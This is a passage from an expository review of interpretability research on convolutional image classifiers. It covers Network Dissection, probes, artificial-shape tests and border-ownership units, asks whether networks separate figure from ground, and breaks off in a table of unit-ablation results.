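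Still, units can pass without having learned much. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the method, published results for AlexNet at several points in its training. After what appear to be only nine training steps, when the weights were still almost random, 55 of the 384 units in conv3 passed, many of them as detectors of a chequered texture. After about 300,000 steps, 101 passed. In conv4, 166 units passed in an early snapshot, with scores of up to 0.14 for grass. Grass fills large areas with an even texture, so a nearly random filter that happens to respond to that texture can presumably overlap with a lot of it.

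The number of different labels is a better sign of learning. In conv3 it rose from 10 to 38 between the two snapshots. Bau and colleagues call this the number of unique detectors and use it to compare networks.

### From colours to objects

Zhou and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement, using a version of AlexNet trained to recognize places instead of objects. Three people wrote a short phrase for each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and other raters judged whether the phrase fitted. The table shows how many units had a phrase that raters accepted. Its last column gives the share of these units for which raters also accepted the label from Network Dissection.

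| Layer | Units with an accepted phrase | Colour | Texture | Part | Object | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 | 71% |

The remaining units had phrases for materials or scenes. Colour falls from 63% of the accepted phrases in conv1 to 6% in conv5, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. Bau and colleagues found the same broad order in AlexNet trained on ImageNet. This is good support for the standard account of the layers, but the levels overlap a great deal. Conv4 has more texture units than any other layer, and objects are already the largest group in conv3.

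Broden's object labels, however, include grass, sky, road and floor, which are usually background, so an "object" here is not necessarily a figure. Of the 101 detectors in conv3 after 300,000 steps, at least 19 are for grass, trees or sky. MIT CSAIL lists 110 detectors in conv3 for a version of AlexNet apparently trained on ImageNet and places together, and at least 14 of those are for grass or sky. These units could help to separate figure from ground by marking the ground, but the label alone isn't enough to show this, since a grass unit may respond just as strongly to a tuft of grass in front of a wall.

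### Does it matter which units one looks at?

A layer with 256 units gives 256 numbers at each position. One could replace them with 256 different mixtures of the same numbers and lose no information. For two units with responses a₁ and a₂, one such replacement is

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2

b₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2

This is a rotation by 45 degrees. If a₁ responds to dogs and a₂ to grass, b₁ responds to both. With suitable weights, the next layer can recover a₁ and a₂ exactly, so the rotated network can be as accurate as the original. If Network Dissection found as many detectors among the mixtures as among the original units, there would be little reason to study individual units in particular. An earlier paper by Szegedy and colleagues had reported that random mixtures were as easy to interpret as individual units.

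When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5 in the place-trained AlexNet, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number fell in both. They also retrained the layers above a rotated layer. Accuracy was then 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation.

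Training therefore aligns units with things people have names for, much more than chance would. This partly answers Szymanski and colleagues, who doubted that each neuron stands for one feature. But the test compares units with random mixtures, and a well-chosen mixture might still match a concept better than any unit does.

### A list with no word for outlines

Bau and colleagues warn that Network Dissection is only as good as its labels. A unit that responds to something Broden doesn't label won't score well. Broden's six categories have no label for outlines or for edges in general, so the method can't identify a unit as an outline detector.

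Network Dissection matches a filter that responds to an edge at one angle to whichever texture contains many such edges, and the match is poor. In the first layer of the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, whose filters look like stripes and coloured blobs, MIT CSAIL found that only 13 of the 96 units pass the cut-off: six for colours, six for textures and one for sky. Of the other 83, 52 have "chequered", "striped", "banded", "zigzagged" or "lined" as their best label, with scores around 0.02. An outline unit in a middle layer would probably also get a poorly matching label. People described one conv4 unit in the place-trained network as responding to horizontal lines, and Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk".

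Two other features of the method make it unsuitable for the figure-ground question. When Bau and colleagues merged the collections, they dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", so no label could describe a unit that responds to the left side of an object. Adding a label for "figure" wouldn't help much, because a unit scores low if it covers only a small part of the area with that label. If figures fill 25% of the labelled area and a unit is active on 0.5% of the labelled area, always inside a figure, it can score at most 0.005/0.25 = 0.02, which is below the cut-off.

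Free-text descriptions avoid the fixed list. For the MILAN project, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) collected people's descriptions, in their own words, of the image regions that activate a unit, and trained a program to write similar ones. The descriptions include "white outlines" and "black and white borders", so some units do look like outline detectors to people who can choose their own words. But these phrases are ambiguous, since a white outline could be a line printed on a sign, and a border could be the frame around a picture. The descriptions also cover only a unit's strongest responses.

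### Edges in patches of background

In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) used measurements of image patches instead of labels. They studied four types of convolutional classifier, including VGG-16, trained on photographs of crops, weeds and flowers. They cut five patches of 20 by 20 pixels from each photograph, one in the centre and one towards each corner, and enlarged them to the network's input size. They then measured properties of each patch, such as the strength and direction of its edges.

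For each unit, a program searched for a rule that separated the patches with the highest activations from those with the lowest, for example that a measure of edge strength lies within a given range. Dalal and colleagues confirmed a rule if the unit responded clearly more strongly to new patches that satisfied it than to new patches that did not. They confirmed 1,402 of 2,174 cases (64.5%) with edge measurements, the highest rate for any family of measurements. Filters for stripes at various angles came next with 60.9%.

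The 64.5% for edge measurements is a share of cases, not of middle-layer units. Each case pairs a unit with a family of measurements, for one set of photographs and one patch position, so the same unit can appear several times. The total excludes cases where the program found no testable rule, and the study used only 50 units per layer, chosen partly because their responses varied a lot. Dalal and colleagues tested edge measurements only at middle depth, so we can't conclude from this result that edges matter more there than in deeper layers. For one family of texture measurements, which they tested at all three depths, the share fell from 55.2% in the middle layers to 33.6% in the deepest.

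This study is relevant to figure and ground because most of its patches contained little or nothing of the plant that the network had to name. If a unit's activation follows edge strength in such patches, the unit is responding to edges in the background, which supports claim 1 (local contrast). Testing claim 2 would require comparing background edges with edges along the outline of a leaf, which the study did not do.

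### Weighted sums of units

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested whether a combination of units matches a mask better than the best single unit. They used the same collection of images, mainly with AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and learned one weight per unit for each of 682 concepts with masks. At each position the prediction is

m = σ(Σ wₖ · 1[aₖ > Tₖ])

Here aₖ is the response of unit k and Tₖ is its threshold, set as in Network Dissection. The term 1[aₖ > Tₖ] equals 1 if the response exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into m, a number between 0 and 1. The position counts as part of the concept if m is above 0.5, that is, if the sum is positive. Training adjusts the weights in the sum so that m matches the masks, while the network itself stays fixed.

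For example, suppose the weights for "dog" are 1 for a fur unit and −1.2 for a carpet unit. On a dog's flank, only the fur unit is active, so the sum is 1 and m is 0.73. On a shaggy rug, both are active, so the sum is −0.2 and m is 0.45. The combination excludes the rug from the dog mask, whereas the fur unit alone would have included it.

The weighted sum did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in conv1, 84.0% in conv3 and 75.7% in conv5. Fong and Vedaldi attribute most of the failures to concepts with few training examples or very small objects. In conv5, scores were highest with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In many photographs, the best single unit for "dog" had no overlap with the dog, often because its activation never reached the threshold. These failures are not visible in a score combined over all images, or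 in pictures of a unit's strongest responses.

This is compatible with the rotation test. Units match concepts better than random mixtures do, and mixtures fitted to a concept match it even better. For objects, the information seems to be spread over a modest number of units, many of which contribute to several concepts. For example, one conv5 unit responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. A figure-ground signal could be spread out in the same way.

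### Reading object masks from hidden layers

Net2Vec's weighted sum is a simple probe. A probe for figure and ground uses the activations at each position to predict whether that position belongs to an object of any kind. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, did this with ResNets of three sizes. They froze the trained classifier and added a small read-out of one or three convolutional layers, with 3 by 3 filters, on top of one of its layers. They trained the read-out to predict either the object mask, which marks all objects, or the class of each pixel.

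A ResNet has five stages, each made up of one or more layers. The table gives the mean intersection over union scores for a one-layer read-out from ResNet-50. The last two columns come from a separate test, which estimated how many units in each stage encode shape and how many encode texture.

| Stage | Object mask | Class of each pixel | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7% | 4.6% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
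| 2 | 52.7% | 6.4% | 14.1% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 59.6% | 10.9% | 14.6% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 33.9% | 15.3% | 37.9% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 50.9% | 17.0% | 33.8% |

The object mask is as easy to read from stage 4 as from stage 5, the last stage, while the class of each pixel is much easier to read from stage 5. Information about where an object is therefore seems to be in place before information about what it is. Combining several stages raised the score for the object mask to 77.3%, so the earlier stages contain some detail that the last one has lost. Most of this information also appears early in training. After 10 passes through ImageNet, a read-out from the last stage reached 97% of its final score.

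These scores look less impressive next to those for an untrained network. A one-layer read-out from the last stage of a ResNet-50 with random weights scored 48.0%, more than the trained network's first stage. With a three-layer read-out, the untrained network reached 58.0%, compared with 79.8% for the trained one. A read-out can therefore achieve part of the score with random features, and a more powerful read-out can achieve more. Training on ImageNet still adds more than 20 points in the last stage. Islam and colleagues give no untrained comparison for the middle stages, which matter most here, so it is unclear how much of stage 3's 59.6% comes from training.

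The estimate of shape units may also include units that respond to the background. To find shape units, Islam and colleagues repainted each photograph in several textures and looked for units that responded similarly to two versions of the same photograph. The two versions share the layout of the background as well as the outline of the object, so a unit that responds to the horizon behind a cow would count as a shape unit.

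They also used the repainted photographs to test the read-outs. The next table compares three ResNet-50 networks: one trained on ImageNet, one trained on a repainted copy of it called Stylized ImageNet, and one trained on both and then on ImageNet again.

| Training | Object mask, ordinary photographs | Object mask, repainted | Class of each pixel, ordinary | Class of each pixel, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
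| ImageNet | 79.8% | 45.7% | 61.6% | 8.5% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 76.4% | 60.3% | 53.7% | 26.4% |
| Both, then ImageNet | 77.8% | 44.5% | 58.0% | 9.0% |

For the standard ImageNet classifier, the object mask score falls by 34 points when the textures change. The read-out had apparently relied heavily on texture, which fits the known tendency of such networks to use texture for their labels. In another test, a read-out limited to the classifier's most texture-specific units did better than one limited to its most shape-specific units.

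Repainting is a harsh test, though, because it gives the object and the background the same texture, which removes a legitimate cue to the boundary between them. The network trained on Stylized ImageNet still scored 60.3%, so the architecture can learn features that locate objects with less help from texture, but ordinary training on ImageNet doesn't seem to encourage this much.

### Figure-ground probes on controlled shapes

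*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) has the most careful controls of the probe studies described here, but it covers 25 vision transformers and no convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, and at every layer each patch can take in information from all the others. Even its early layers can therefore use context outside the receptive field of an early convolutional unit. For this reason, the results can't be carried over to AlexNet or ResNet, though the same method could be used to study them.

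The study trained a separate probe for each layer, on photographs with one dominant object:

p = σ(w · f + b)

Here f is the list of activations for one patch, w holds one weight for each activation, b is a bias, and p is the predicted probability that the patch is figure. The probe takes one patch at a time, so unlike a 3 by 3 read-out it can't combine neighbouring patches, and any use of context has to come from the network. The study left patches containing both figure and ground out of the training and the scores, so it tests whether the probe can identify which region is the object, but not whether it can locate the exact outline.

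On new photographs of the same kind, the best probe for each network classified between 95.8% and 98.2% of patches correctly. Three controls help interpret these accuracies.

The comparison first requires an untrained network as a baseline, because Islam and colleagues' results show that random features contain a good deal of information about an image. Probes on untrained transformers did much worse than probes on trained ones, so the architecture alone doesn't explain how well the trained ones did.

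Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle. A guess based only on a patch's position was right 79.8% of the time, so a probe with 80% accuracy could have learned only where the centre of the image is.

The third control uses new images in which the cues no longer occur together. The study tested the same probes, unchanged, on images with random textures or colours in place of the original ones. In some versions the figure and the ground exchanged textures, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning that a certain texture meant "figure". Other images contained artificial shapes that isolated one cue at a time: a region surrounded by background, a region with a convex border, stripes with parallel sides, or columns with symmetrical sides. The table gives the range of accuracies for all 25 networks and for the six trained to recognise objects, which are closest to the classifiers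 discussed here. The best region rule is the most accurate of three simple rules that use the exact regions and choose one by its size or distance from the centre.

| Test images | All 25 networks | Six object-recognition networks | Guess from position | Best region rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.8–98.2% | 95.8–98.2% | 79.8% | 92.4% |
| Random textures or colours | 85.8–98.6% | 85.8–94.6% | 79.8% | 94.4% |
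| Surrounded shape | 78.7–98.6% | 78.7–94.3% | 72.1% | 66.0% |
| Convex region | 55.5–73.0% | 55.5–62.6% | 53.1% | 55.0% |
| Parallel stripes | 49.8–65.2% | 49.8–53.5% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Symmetrical columns | 50.1–56.7% | 50.4–51.8% | 50.1% | 52.3% |

Surrounded shapes are better evidence than random textures, which would be inconclusive alone because nine of the networks did worse on them than the rule that chooses a region by area. The simple rules do badly on surrounded shapes, and the shapes are random, so a network can't succeed by recognising a familiar object. The best probes were still right for nearly every patch. Since the same texture can be figure in one image and ground in another, this comes close to claim 3 (a signal for which side is the object), at least for whole regions and in transformers. The preference for convex regions was weaker, and there was no clear preference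 for symmetrical ones.

Testing only on photographs can overstate how well early layers separate figure from ground. On ordinary photographs, accuracy rose in the first few layers, peaked around the middle and in some networks declined towards the end. But on the controlled images, probes for the early layers performed at about chance, so their success on photographs must have come from features that merely tend to accompany objects, such as particular colours or sharp detail. Islam and colleagues' scores for the early stages of ResNet-50 could have the same explanation, since they tested new textures only on the last stage.

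### Information that the classifier may not use

A successful probe doesn't show that the classifier uses the information, because the weights that extract it are part of the probe. The classifier's later layers may combine the same activations differently.

Suppose one unit's response, a₁, is 1 when the object is on the left of an edge and 0 when it is on the right, and a second unit's response, a₂, is the opposite. A probe on this layer can identify the object's side perfectly by calculating a₁ − a₂, which is 1 for left and −1 for right. If the next layer calculates a₁ + a₂, much as InceptionV1's boundary units do with opposite changes in detail, it gets 1 for both sides, so the side has no effect on the label.

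The experiments with convex regions give an example of this gap, although in a probe rather than a classifier. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* trained new probes directly on these images, and they reached 87.9% to 97.7% accuracy, compared with 55.5% to 73.0% for the probes trained on photographs. The transformers contained the information about which region was convex, but the probes trained on photographs made little use of it. Researchers can test whether a classifier also makes little use of a figure-ground signal by removing the units that Network Dissection has labelled or the direction that a probe reads.

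## Testing units with artificial shapes and borders

In photographs, colour, texture and sharpness often change together at an object's outline, which makes it hard to tell which of them a unit responds to. Neurophysiologists have the same problem when they record from a single neuron in an animal's brain, and they often deal with it by showing the animal simple drawings. They can change one property of a drawn shape at a time and see which change affects the response.

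The method is easier to use on a network, because a network gives the same response to a drawing every time and can process tens of thousands of drawings. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair applied it to AlexNet in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018). Later researchers have used it to look for units that prefer blur, and for units that signal which side of an edge belongs to the object.

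### Curved outlines in AlexNet

Many neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the monkey's visual pathway, respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil and colleagues looked for units with the same preference. They used 51 closed shapes at up to eight rotations each, a set of 362 drawings that an earlier study had shown to monkeys. The shapes were white on black and 32 pixels in size, small enough to fit inside the receptive fields of every layer from conv2 upwards.

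They then fitted each unit's responses with a model that neurophysiologists use for V4. At any point on the outline, the match with the unit's preference is

match = exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(θ − μ_θ)² / 2σ_θ²)

Here c is the curvature at that point, which is negative for a dent and close to 1 for a sharp tip, and θ is the point's direction from the centre of the shape. The two values of μ are the unit's preferred curvature and direction, and the two values of σ are its tolerances. For conv2 unit 113, for example, the preferred feature is a sharp tip at 135 degrees (upper left), with a tolerance of 23 degrees. A sharp tip in exactly that direction gives a match of 1. If the tip is directly left of the centre, 45 degrees away, the match falls to exp(−45²/(2 × 23²)), or about 0.15. The correlation between the model's predictions and this unit's responses was 0.78.

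The model also fitted many other units well, and the best of these fits came close to the best among 109 V4 neurons. Training was partly responsible, because only 14% of units in a network with random weights had a correlation above 0.5. The model failed almost completely when Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, so it can't fit just any set of responses.

But a good fit at one position is not enough, because a neuron that responds to the upper-left tip of an object should do so wherever the object is in its receptive field. Unit 113 fails this test. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response was still 87% of its maximum, but its responses had near-zero correlation with those to the same shapes in the centre, so it was responding to different shapes.

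This was typical of conv2. Tolerance to position rose steadily through the network, but the typical unit matched or exceeded the typical V4 neuron only in conv5 and the three fully connected layers. Random weights reduced this tolerance even more than they reduced the fit to curvature. This is a little surprising, because researchers often assume that convolution and pooling alone provide tolerance to position.

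Pospisil and colleagues give the distribution of both measures instead of a single count of V4-like units. They conclude that only the middle to deeper layers have substantial numbers of units close to good examples from V4. The best match was in the second fully connected layer, well past the intermediate layers.

### From drawn shapes back to photographs

A unit tuned to the outlines of white shapes may not respond to the outlines of objects in photographs. To check, Pospisil and colleagues took the ten most V4-like units in each layer from conv2 upwards, found the patches from 50,000 photographs that excited and suppressed each unit most, and made deconvnet pictures of those patches.

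In conv2, the units responded as strongly to lines and textures on a bedspread or a chair cushion as to the edges of objects. Unit 113 responded to lines at one angle. It had responded most strongly to shapes with a tip at the upper left because those shapes have long edges at that angle.

The units in conv3 to conv5 looked more like outline detectors. One conv3 unit responded to the rounded lower borders of light objects, particularly dogs' paws. A conv5 unit responded to upward points, such as wolves' ears and steeples, and another to the rounded tops of white dogs' heads. Several units responded to whole circles, including one in conv4 that preferred vehicle wheels.

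Pospisil and colleagues call the photographs "qualitatively consistent with selectivity for object boundaries", and write that such a representation may begin to emerge in a network trained without boundary information. Their caution is justified, because they judged a few units per layer by eye, after choosing them for their responses to outlines. Claim 2 (a preference for the outlines of objects) also requires that these units respond less to a curved shadow or a printed curve, which Pospisil and colleagues didn't measure.

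The white-on-black drawings also make it hard to tell whether a unit detects which side is the object or just which side is lighter, because the object was always lighter. Conv3 unit 20, for example, responded to the upper borders of bright things such as flames, but was suppressed by the upper borders of dark things, often the hair on people's heads. A unit that signalled "the object is below this edge" would respond to both, since both are the tops of objects, but this one seems to respond only when the lighter side is below.

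Pospisil and colleagues suggest a more demanding test, in which one shape partly covers another. The visible part of the shape behind then has a notch, whose edge belongs to the shape in front. V4 neurons respond less to such accidental contours than to the real outline. A unit in AlexNet that did the same would have to use some information about which shape the contour belongs to.

Shape also accounted for only part of these units' responses. For the V4-like units in conv2 to conv4, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best drawing. In the final layer, the ratio was more than eight. Two conv4 units, however, responded more to a plain white circle than to any photograph.

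### Units that prefer blur

Entezari and Bair drew each of the same 362 shapes at seven levels of blur, from none to so much that little of the shape remained, and presented all 2,534 images to AlexNet. A unit passed their looser test if its average response was higher at some intermediate level than at either extreme. To pass the stricter test, this average also had to exceed the unit's response to every individual shape at the two extremes.

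In conv2, 28 of the 256 units passed the looser test, and seven of those also passed the stricter one. For the three clearest cases, almost all of the top photographs had a sharp object elsewhere in the frame, and the patch that excited the unit was out of focus. These units therefore respond mostly to background in photographs, although their response doesn't require the blurred region to be behind anything. Another of the seven preferred gradual shading, which can belong to an object, as with the reflections on the rounded body of a vacuum cleaner.

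Only one of the seven responded to a boundary between a sharp region and a blurred one. The test is bad at finding such units. Suppose a unit adds 1 for fine detail on its left and 1 for blur on its right. A texture that is sharp across the whole receptive field gives a response of 1, and so does the same texture blurred throughout, because blurring it removes 1 on the left and adds 1 on the right. Only an image with different amounts of blur on the two sides would reveal the preference, and none of the drawings had this.

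Entezari and Bair therefore looked at the top photographs and deconvnet pictures for all 256 units. They judged that 36 units (14%) responded mainly to boundaries between sharp and blurred regions, and that another 16 did so secondarily. Like InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, these units support claim 1 (local contrast) but not claim 3. The result also shows that a set of drawings can miss a common type of unit if it leaves out the variation those units respond to.

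### Why simple bars stop working

To test how a unit responds to an edge, an experimenter has to know where to put the edge. The calculated receptive field gives only an outer limit. Neurophysiologists find the right place by moving a bar around until the neuron responds. *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023) tests how well this method works in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, where the answer can be checked.

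Fu presented 33,984 black or white bars of different lengths, widths, angles and positions. For each unit, Fu kept the bars that produced at least half the maximum response and summed them, weighted by response, to make a map. Fu made the reference maps with guided backpropagation, averaged over the 100 photograph patches that excited each unit most. Guided backpropagation is a questionable way to identify the features a unit responds to, but Fu used it only to locate where the unit responds. Fu also made maps by covering parts of the photographs with random noise and measuring the change in response, and these were almost identical to the reference maps.

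In AlexNet's conv2, the maps made with bars were in roughly the right place, with a correlation of 0.81 between the horizontal centres of the two kinds of map. Agreement fell quickly in the deeper layers, and VGG16 showed a similar decline. In ResNet18, agreement rose and fell from layer to layer, perhaps because of the network's shortcut connections.

Colour explains some of the failures. One conv3 unit in AlexNet responds to a magenta spot near the centre of its receptive field, but tests with black and white bars located the field off to one side. Tests with magenta bars located it correctly. However, adding six colours to the tests didn't change the overall decline.

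Bars are weak stimuli for these units. The best black or white bar usually produced less than half the average response to the top ten photograph patches, and some units didn't respond positively to any bar. Fu suggests that many units need a combination of texture, colour and shape. So when a deep unit doesn't respond to a drawn edge, it is hard to tell whether the unit ignores object boundaries or responds to them only when there is a texture such as fur on one side.

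### The border-ownership test

The test for claim 3 (a signal for which side is the object) comes from a 2000 experiment on monkeys by Zhou, Friedman and von der Heydt, which *Early recurrence enables figure border ownership* (2019) describes. A vertical edge with light on its left and dark on its right could be the right side of a light square on a dark background, or the left side of a dark square on a light background. Through a small window around the edge, the two pictures are identical.

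The usual measure is an index that compares the response with the object on the left, R_L, to the response with it on the right, R_R:

index = (R_L − R_R) / (R_L + R_R)

Responses of 9 and 3 give an index of 6/12 = 0.5. A unit that responds only to local contrast responds equally to both pictures, so its index is 0. The index is negative if the unit responds more strongly when the object is on the right.

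One pair of pictures isn't enough, because the light square has a dark background and the dark square has a light one. A unit that simply responds more to dark surroundings could also respond with 9 and 3. To rule this out, experimenters add two pictures with the contrast reversed. They then combine the responses to the two pictures with the object on the left, and do the same for the two with the object on the right. The next table shows how four invented units would respond.

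| What the unit prefers | Light square on left | Dark square on right | Dark square on left | Light square on right | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light to the left of the edge | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Dark surroundings | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| An object on the left | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.5 |
| A light object on the left | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 |

The table also shows why testing only with white shapes on black can be misleading. With only light squares, the unit in the first row would respond with 9 when the square was on the left and 3 when it was on the right. Its index would seem to be 0.5, even though the unit does not distinguish objects from background. The same problem makes AlexNet's apparent outline detectors hard to interpret.

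The size of the square matters too. The small window, known as the classical receptive field, is the region where a stimulus alone can drive the unit, and it should contain only the shared edge. The unit can respond differently to the two pictures only if it also receives context from outside this window. In a network without feedback, that context has to lie within the calculated receptive field, which is 51 pixels wide in AlexNet's conv2. If the edge runs through the centre of that field and the square is more than 51 pixels wide, the square's corners fall outside the field and both pictures give the unit the same input. Its index must then be 0, whatever its weights are. A conv5 unit has a receptive field 163 pixels wide, so its response can in principle differ between the pictures even with much larger squares.

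A real preference should also persist when the square's size and position change slightly. If it doesn't, the unit may only be responding to one corner that falls on a sensitive part of its receptive field.

The index is hard to compare between studies because it depends on the baseline. Adding 100 to responses of 9 and 3 leaves the difference at 6 but reduces the index from 0.5 to 0.03. In *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025) added 1 to every response to avoid negative values. This reduced the index for one unit at one moment from 0.68 to 0.015.

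Squares are far simpler than anything in a photograph, so a preference found with them might not carry over. It seems to carry over in monkeys, at least. Hu, von der Heydt and Niebur (2019) note in *Figure-Ground Organization in Natural Scenes* that border-ownership neurons also give consistent signals for complex natural scenes.

### A network that learned border ownership from video

Ye and colleagues found many border-ownership units in PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. PredNet has four layers with feedback between them and keeps some information from one frame to the next. It had learned from videos from car-mounted cameras in Germany, with no labels for objects or backgrounds.

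They showed the network squares at ten orientations, in both contrasts and on both sides of the shared edge. They considered only units whose classical receptive field included the middle of that edge and none of the square's other borders. To test whether a unit's preference for one side was real, they shuffled the labels for the square's side 5,000 times and compared the results with the one from the true labels. About 5% of units should pass this test by chance. In the three upper layers, 20 to 40% of the eligible units that compute prediction errors passed, compared with 8.7% in the lowest layer.

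The preference generally held when Ye and colleagues moved the square or varied its width from 10 to 80 pixels. They also broke the square into pieces and showed one piece at a time with the shared edge. Most pieces reduced the response more when they were on the non-preferred side. The preference therefore came from several parts of the outline, not a single sensitive spot.

To see whether PredNet uses its border-ownership units, Ye and colleagues fixed the activity of some of them at zero and measured how much the prediction error grew. They did the same to an equal number of eligible units that had failed the border-ownership test. For videos of moving squares, switching off border-ownership units increased the error more in most parts of the network. This was still true when they compared only groups of units that responded equally strongly to the videos, so overall activity alone doesn't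 explain the difference.

The evidence from real driving videos is weaker. In one part of the network, switching off border-ownership units again did more damage, but the set of videos was too small and varied for a precise comparison between equally responsive groups of units.

Claim 3 holds for PredNet, and something close to claim 4 (that the output depends on the signal) holds for its own task. PredNet shows that a network can learn border ownership without anyone marking figures in its training images. This makes sense for video, because the parts of an object tend to move together, and knowing which side of an edge belongs to the object helps predict which pixels will move.

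Photographs don't provide this incentive. When Ye and colleagues trained another copy of PredNet on sequences that repeated a single still frame, border-ownership units were no more common than expected by chance. This result doesn't rule out such units in photo classifiers, because the copy only had to reproduce the picture it had just seen, which requires much less knowledge of objects than naming them does.

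### Border ownership without feedback

In principle, a network without PredNet's feedback can do the same in a single pass. *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* (Supèr, Romeo and Keil, 2010) describes a hand-built, three-layer model with no feedback that signals one side of a border. The model relies on surround inhibition, in which activity around a unit's receptive field lowers the unit's response.

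Yip, Moroze and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching human visual perception through AI-based representation of figure-ground segregation*, trained several convolutional networks on simple overlapping shapes, then removed parts of the contours to find out which parts the networks needed. The networks could still infer border ownership, but they relied disproportionately on places that resemble junctions, where one contour meets another.

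Junctions, like line endings, are useful because the contour that stops there usually belongs to the surface behind. A short stretch of edge between two junctions doesn't show which surface is behind.

Yip and colleagues found a progression from local edges in the networks' early layers to border-ownership signals in the later ones. Accuracy rose almost in proportion to the amount of context in the picture. They take this as support for theories in which feedback and lateral connections help the brain manage with less information.

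Border-ownership units can form in an ordinary convolutional design like that of these networks, so the lack of feedback in AlexNet or VGG doesn't rule them out. But the networks that have them were trained on pictures designed around overlapping shapes. ImageNet photographs also contain many junctions, though a classifier may not need them to name the object.

According to Ye and colleagues, an earlier study by Hu, Khan, Niebur and Tripp found border-ownership signals in a single-pass network trained to divide scenes into regions, but the signals did not hold across object sizes. They also seemed to depend on differences inside the classical receptive field, which the test is meant to exclude by keeping the two pictures identical there.

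### A border-ownership unit in AlexNet

*Artiphysiology Tool Box* (Fu, 2021) applies the test to an ordinary photo classifier. Its code, written for AlexNet and VGG16, uses pictures of single squares, overlapping squares, and C-shaped figures. An edge on the inside of the C can border a compact region that is a gap, not an object. This makes the C-shaped figures a useful control for units that treat any compact region as the figure.

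The code counts a unit as selective for border ownership alone if changing the object's side affects the response more than twice as much as reversing the contrast, and if the preferred side is the same for both contrasts. Because a network always gives the same response to the same image, Fu varies the size, angle, position and shade of the shapes slightly and checks how often the preferred side stays the same.

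In the 2023 thesis, Fu describes unit 132 in AlexNet's conv2 layer as preferring objects on the left, and traces how it works. The unit takes input from conv1 filters that respond to edges of opposite contrast. Because it adds their responses, its output doesn't depend on whether the square is light or dark, much as with InceptionV1's boundary units. However, its weights differ between the left and right sides. Each conv2 filter is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, and in the inputs that matter most for this unit, all the weights in the two right-hand columns are negative.

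Those columns lie 8 and 16 pixels to the right of the centre. If a small square is on the right of the shared edge, its far side can fall on the negative weights and reduce the response. If the square is on the left, its far side misses them. The unit therefore responds more to the square on the left, in either contrast, even though the shared edge is the same.

This is a border-ownership signal by the usual definition, and it appears surprisingly early in the network, but the mechanism suggests it is crude. The unit seems to detect an edge with no second edge just to its right, so it would presumably treat a narrow strip of sky between two tree trunks as an object. With a large square, the far side is outside the receptive field and can't affect the response. PredNet's units, by contrast, combined evidence from several parts of the outline and worked for squares of many sizes.

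Fu does not report how many AlexNet units passed or failed the test, or any border-ownership results for VGG16, so unit 132 could be one of many or a rare accident. Conv3 to conv5 are more interesting because their receptive fields can include corners and junctions on larger objects. But simple bars become unreliable for finding a unit's receptive field in these layers, so a fair test would probably have to start from photographs of real objects, with the same patch of edge pasted into scenes where the object is on one side or the other.

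## Switching off units and directions

Unit 132 in AlexNet's conv2 layer prefers objects on the left of an edge, but its responses to drawings don't show whether later layers use this preference. Probes also don't show whether later layers use the information they decode.

To find out whether the classifier uses a signal, researchers have to change that signal inside the network while keeping the photograph the same, and see whether the label changes. They usually do this by ablation, which means switching off a unit or removing a direction of activity. The label may stay the same even though the classifier uses the removed signal, if other units carry a copy of it. Ablation may also cause errors when the signal is irrelevant, if the later layers then receive input unlike any in the training data.

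### Removing units from a scene classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They forced one unit at a time to output zero in the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, which has 512 units. Without retraining the network, they measured how well it could still tell each kind of scene from all the others. Random guessing would score 50% on this two-way test.

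The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows what happened when Bau and colleagues removed larger groups. They ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on different images, so the result isn't due to units that happened to matter only in the training images.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
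|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

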